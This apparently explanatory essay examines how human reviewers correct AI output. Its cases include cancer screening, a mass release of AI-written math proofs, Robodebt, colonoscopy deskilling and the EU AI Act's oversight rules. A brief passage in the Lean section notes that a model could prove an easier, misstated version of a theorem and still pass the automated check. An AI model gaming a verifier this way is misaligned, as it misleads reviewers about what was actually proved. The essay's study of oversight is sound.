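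Even so, cutting the readings by 44% without missing more cancers is impressive. It is also somewhat reassuring after the laboratory study in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions. In normal use, the benefits of the software's advice seem to have at least made up for any such mistakes. But the trial can't separate the effect of the score from that of the marks, because the AI group had both.

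This arrangement differs from correcting a failed answer. The software sends a mammogram to two radiologists because it looks risky, before anyone has given an answer that could fail a test. The radiologists decide for themselves whether to call the woman back, so they don't have to repair the software's reasoning or prompt it to try again. A radiologist reads every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores.

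In the invented batch of 100 circuits, the equivalent would be for one assistant to review the 81 answers that passed the check and two to review the 19 that failed. This would take 119 reviews, about 40% fewer than the 200 needed if two assistants reviewed every answer. The loop needs only 19 reviews, and the extra 100 would be hard to justify for homework solutions, though not for a cancer diagnosis.

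Unlike most answer-checking systems, the trial also had a way to find missed errors. A woman whose cancer the screening missed may later develop symptoms, and her diagnosis then enters the records. When a homework solver releases a wrong answer, no later record reveals the error unless a student complains.

### More proofs than people to read them

In mathematics, AI is producing work faster than competent people can review it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A specialist may need days to read a single research paper closely enough to vouch for it.

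Many of the manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge, gives OpenAI's figure of 300 main results formalised out of 719 manuscripts, or 42%. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean in mathematics, gives a figure of around 45% for papers with some Lean code.

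For the other manuscripts, software hadn't yet checked the main result, so people had to read the proof. These manuscripts resemble the 17 circuit problems that the simulator couldn't handle. The release's *README* file included a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error in one invalidated both its argument and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code.

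Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 14 other manuscripts had needed repairs by 10 October, which they call normal in frontier mathematics. The 17 manuscripts with known problems made up 2.4% of the release. That is low for research at this level, but it includes only errors that people found in the first four days.

Reviewing the roughly 420 manuscripts without a formalised main result would take one specialist about nine years if each needed a working week. Hundreds of mathematicians could share the work, but perhaps only a handful are qualified to judge any given paper, and they have their own research to do. Reviewers also have little information about where the model struggled, because only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, according to Leech and colleagues.

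Lean greatly reduces the work of reviewing a proof. Once a proof has passed, a reviewer no longer has to follow the argument, but still has to confirm that the statement in the code is the theorem in the paper. Xena gives the example of a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The code also allows zero, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a solution and the statement is false.

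That slip would do little damage, because no proof of a false statement would pass the check. A slip that made the theorem too easy would be worse, because the model could prove the easier version and the check would accept it, missing an error caused by misreading the question.

Someone who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements quickly, but some comparisons are long. Xena describes a statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Another company, Axiom, has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and its statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The author suggests that Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement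 is right. This is reasonable, because a mistake in such an intricate statement would probably make it false.

The Lean code may also prove less than the paper's main result. Xena found this in around 38 of 290 theorems that came with code. For example, one manuscript sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that software had checked the whole result.

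Even rerunning the check can require a more powerful computer than one person has. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long. The author's own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think releases on this scale are harmful whether or not the proofs are correct. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they argue that mathematicians come to accept a theorem by reading, criticising and using it, and that mathematicians have too little attention to do this for hundreds of manuscripts at once. In their view, posting a result is different from submitting it to that process.

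They are right that a proof can be checked without anyone understanding it, and understanding is much of what mathematicians want from a proof. But their argument is weaker as an objection to the results, because a theorem that Lean has checked is true even if nobody has read the proof, provided its statement is right. Reading the statement usually takes far less attention than reading the proof, so each manuscript that OpenAI formalises saves reviewers a great deal of work. The company has said it will add more formalisations as it obtains them and pay for workshops on the major results.

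In the meantime, reviewers could start with the unformalised manuscripts that other manuscripts depend on. A reviewer who read just one paper and found the sign error before release would have prevented three withdrawals.

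## Institutional studies: relying too much on the human fix

A reviewer who approves a faulty draft is relying too much on the AI. An organisation can also rely too much on the reviewer by assuming that an answer is right because a person could have corrected it. In the circuit study, 27 of the 33 remaining errors never received a human comment.

Policymakers often make the same assumption. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a person in the loop is quickly becoming US policymakers' default safeguard for AI in government. Three earlier works explain why that safeguard can fail.

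### Bainbridge, Elish and Green

The oldest argument comes from Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of automated industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she noted that designers who consider people unreliable automate what they can, then leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. This takes more skill than normal running, but operators get no practice at it while they watch the machine.

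Bainbridge also cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect these events, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. In the circuit solver, the simulator serves as the alarm, and it can fail to flag an error when the simulation is based on the same misreading as the model's solution.

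Bainbridge herself provides much of the reply. She concludes that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers", and a reviewer with a failed homework solution is under far less pressure than a pilot. She also notes that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that engineers tend to treat human variability as a liability, but describes it as an asset that most of their solutions depend on. For example, a reviewer may notice that a question omits a component value, which nobody programmed the simulator to detect. Bainbridge's warning applies most to a loop that works so well that it rarely needs human correction. She writes that such systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training".

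Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 partly fits this description. An Uber test car was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian, while the safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses the case in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). According to this guide, US investigators found that the driver's distraction kept her from acting in time, but also that Uber's design did too little to ensure that she was paying attention. Prosecutors charged the driver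 but not the company.

Some blame can still be fair. The driver could have watched the road, and reviewers would have less reason to be careful if they were never held responsible for their work. Elish's argument is best read as a demand that responsibility match control. It is reasonable to hold a reviewer responsible for a bad correction if they had the diagram, the simulator and ten minutes, but not if they had only the model's solution and 30 seconds. Unfair blame also doesn't show that review is useless, since removing the driver would not have made the Uber car safer.

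Green (2022) makes the broadest criticism, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people can't reliably do the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. Green proposes instead that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should justify using it, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval.

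Approval in advance can't correct an individual mistake, though. Even a good benefits system will sometimes wrongly refuse someone, who then needs a person with the power to reverse the decision. For some work, human review is also the best check available. The simulator couldn't handle 17 of the circuit problems, and Lean had not checked the main result of more than half of OpenAI's manuscripts. In the medical notes described earlier, human review removed most of the clinically significant errors. That result is a good argument for review, and it is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce before they depend on human review.

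### When accuracy includes the human fixes

Chen and colleagues report their circuit solver's accuracy at each stage, including 91.57% before anyone intervened and 97.59% afterwards. An instructor who saw only the higher figure might use the software without reviewers and get more than three times as many wrong solutions as expected.

Two very different systems can also have the same accuracy after review. In this invented comparison, the weaker model has a better check and better reviewers.

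| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Right without a person | 80% | 60% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 95% |
| Repair rate | 90% | 95% |
| Right after review | 96.2% | 96.1% |
| Wrong answers sent to reviewers, per 1,000 | 180 | 380 |

The weaker system needs more than twice as many repairs to reach the same accuracy. Its accuracy could also fall much further if reviewers are ill, busy or less skilled than those in the test.

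In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with misleading investors about its AI. They allege that he claimed the software completed purchases automatically, when contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero. Customers could still receive what they ordered, so the number of successful purchases would not have revealed that people were doing the work.

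A report on such a system should give its accuracy on the same cases with and without human correction, the share of cases escalated, and the human time spent. Teams could do this with little extra work by saving the model's last answer before a reviewer changes it. They should also rerun some escalated cases without human help.

The rate at which reviewers agree with the software is a poor substitute for these figures. The EDPS (2025) cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS reasonably asks whether the officers were using their own judgment. But perfect reviewers would also agree with the system in 95% of cases if it were right 95% of the time. To judge the officers' review, an auditor needs to know what they did when the system was wrong.

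### Repairs that leave the cause in place

Correcting one case does not stop the same fault from causing errors in others. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, is an expensive example. It compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and demanded repayment where the two differed.

The scheme often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Somebody who earned $26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for the other six, would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even while out of work. An employee who cancelled that debt would have helped one person, but the same calculation would have kept producing false debts for others.

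The EDPS reports that many employees processed notices without proper review because internal policies and targets rewarded volume over accuracy. In theory they could override the software, but management had given them little reason to do so.

The circuit solver has a more innocent version of the problem. Its detector often missed voltage sources in the diagrams with IEC symbols. A proofreader could correct any resulting misreadings one at a time, but training the detector on IEC symbols could prevent many of them.

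The EDPS's later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is stricter and advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm. This is sensible for decisions about people's rights but would be too strict for homework solutions. People handled over a third of the original circuit problems and still saved most of the time needed to write the solutions by hand.

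A log of individual corrections can help improve the system. For each case, it should record the original answer, the reviewer's change, and whether the fault was in the reading, the reasoning or the check, because each kind of fault needs a different fix. For example, 50 reversed batteries suggest a problem with the reader, while 50 false alarms suggest a problem with the simulator's input.

Airbnb has tested this approach in customer support. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that suggests replies and finds relevant help articles for support staff. During their normal work, the staff chose between suggested replies, explained why they used or rejected them, marked irrelevant articles and reported missing information. Airbnb then used this feedback to update its models.

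In a pilot with US staff, the system's recall (the share of relevant articles it found) rose by 11.7%, and its precision (the share of its top results that were relevant) rose by 14.8%. The helpfulness of its replies rose by 8.4%, and staff used them 4.5% more often. Greater use could partly reflect greater trust, so the retrieval results are better evidence that the system improved. Updates also took weeks instead of months.

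The closest result for circuits comes from Sun and colleagues. Their list of known misreadings helped improve the grading of new homework, although a second attempt alone may explain some of the gain.

A log that contains only escalated cases omits the errors that the check missed, which is a serious gap. At Georgia Tech, human comments on the original 83 problems mostly addressed reasoning, but misreadings caused most of the errors that remained in the larger study. Training only on those comments could have improved the part of the system that the simulator already checked well. The log should also include errors that people find in accepted answers, and developers should measure any improvement on new cases.

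### Skills that fade

Reviewers who solve fewer problems themselves may become worse at correcting them. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and that they acquire this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing the results. She worried that automated plants relied on former manual operators whose skills the next generation would never acquire. A circuit course could have the same problem if its future teaching assistants learn mainly by approving AI solutions.

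The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. They compared the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, during the three months before the AI's introduction and the three months after.

| | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
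|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, adenoma detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. If AI use caused the drop, a doctor would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 whenever the software was unavailable.

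The study can't establish that cause, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Tiredness or a heavier workload might explain some of the drop. Detection was also lower with AI switched on than before AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. A change in workload or patients could have lowered detection after AI arrived, both with and without it switched on.

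Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose their skill. They may instead have become less attentive on days when the software was off. Inattention would still harm patients, but a reminder might fix it, whereas regaining lost skill would take practice. A stronger study would introduce AI at randomly chosen hospitals, keep workloads similar, and regularly test doctors without it.

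The result is worrying enough to justify some precautions that take little time. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator. The EDPS checklist recommends periodically testing operators without the system's help. In a circuit course, each assistant could solve five problems a week from scratch, which would take about 50 minutes. Using problems whose answers the simulator had accepted would also help find errors it missed.

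### More cases for the same reviewers

Automation makes it easy to produce more cases, but each review still takes a person's time. Australia's welfare agency opened about 20,000 debt inquiries a year before the Robodebt scheme and about 20,000 a week under it. Giving each inquiry the same attention as before would have taken roughly 52 times as much staff time.

Social media companies have a similar problem. The EDPS describes moderators who have only seconds to judge whether a post flagged by software is harmful. In comments to the Financial Times, quoted by the Ford School (2025), Green likewise pointed to overseers with many cases and tight schedules. A person still formally reviews each case, so checking only whether a review took place would not reveal the decline in its quality.

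The EDPS checklist recommends a limit on cases per shift, no other duties during oversight work, and breaks after demanding decisions. Organisations should set the limit by measuring how many errors reviewers catch at different workloads. They also need a rule for handling cases above the limit.

Suppose a course has 300 circuits with the same error rates as the invented batch, and one assistant with two hours for review. The check flags 57 answers. At 3 minutes each, the assistant can review 40, leaving 17. If the software releases those 17, about 13 wrong solutions that the check caught will reach students. If it withholds them, either an instructor spends nearly three hours writing solutions or students wait until the next day.

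Withholding an answer is often the better choice, but a reviewer needs permission to do it. The checklist calls for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator halt the whole system without fear of punishment. Such authority would be useful when a reviewer sees the same misreading ten times in a row and suspects that many others have passed the automated checks.

Formal permission to withhold a solution may not be enough if the organisation has other priorities. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more inclined to follow recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers whose manager rewards only speed will probably withhold very few solutions.

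### Auditing the answers that passed

None of these measures detects wrong answers that pass the check and that nobody reviews. To find those, an organisation has to examine a random sample of accepted answers. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate, but the number of answers sampled matters more than the percentage.

In the invented batch, a 10% sample of the 81 accepted answers is eight, which have only a 41% chance of including any of the five errors. If the batch were 100 times larger, the sample would be 810 answers, enough to estimate the detection rate at 75%, give or take about 5 percentage points.

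Solving 810 circuits independently would take 135 hours at 10 minutes each, compared with 95 hours to review all the escalated cases. A sample of 300 seems a reasonable compromise for a large course, since it would take 50 hours and typically place the detection rate between about 68% and 84%. A small course could combine samples from several terms, as long as the model and the material stayed the same.

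Auditors, like second reviewers, should start from the original diagram. The EDPS also suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. This is a good way to find errors, but an answer based on a shared misreading can look high-confidence, so some of the sample should be completely random.

The EDPS points out that audits come too late for people already harmed by a wrong decision and do not directly help people whose cases fall outside the sample. An instructor can send students a corrected solution, but repaying a wrongly collected debt may not undo the damage. When an audit finds a repeated fault, the organisation should correct the sampled cases and search its other past cases for the same fault.

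Planting known errors can show whether reviewers are paying attention between audits. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Airport X-ray software avoids much of this problem. It inserts images of fictional threats into real scans and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed each one, so they can tell afterwards which threats were planted.

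### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include certain products that already need safety approval (Annex I) and uses such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III). Annex III also covers AI that evaluates learning outcomes, which can include exam grading. A solver that only prepares reference solutions for an instructor is probably not covered.

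The Act divides the work between providers, which develop a system, and deployers, which use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

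According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk as defined by the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

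These rules address several of the failures described above, especially in Robodebt, where staff had little practical authority. The duty concerning automation bias is weaker. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness alone may also achieve little, since even the doctors trained in AI in the Pakistani trial did worse when the advice contained errors.

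Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. They also don't require deployers to publish accuracy with and without human help. A deployer could appoint a competent overseer with full authority and still not know how many errors that person catches.

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. One reason for the delay was late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

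The amendment also relaxed a separate duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Once Article 26 applies, it will still require competent, trained overseers for high-risk systems.

Older systems get further exemptions. If a private school buys a high-risk grading system that was on the market before 2 December 2027, the oversight rules will apply only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.
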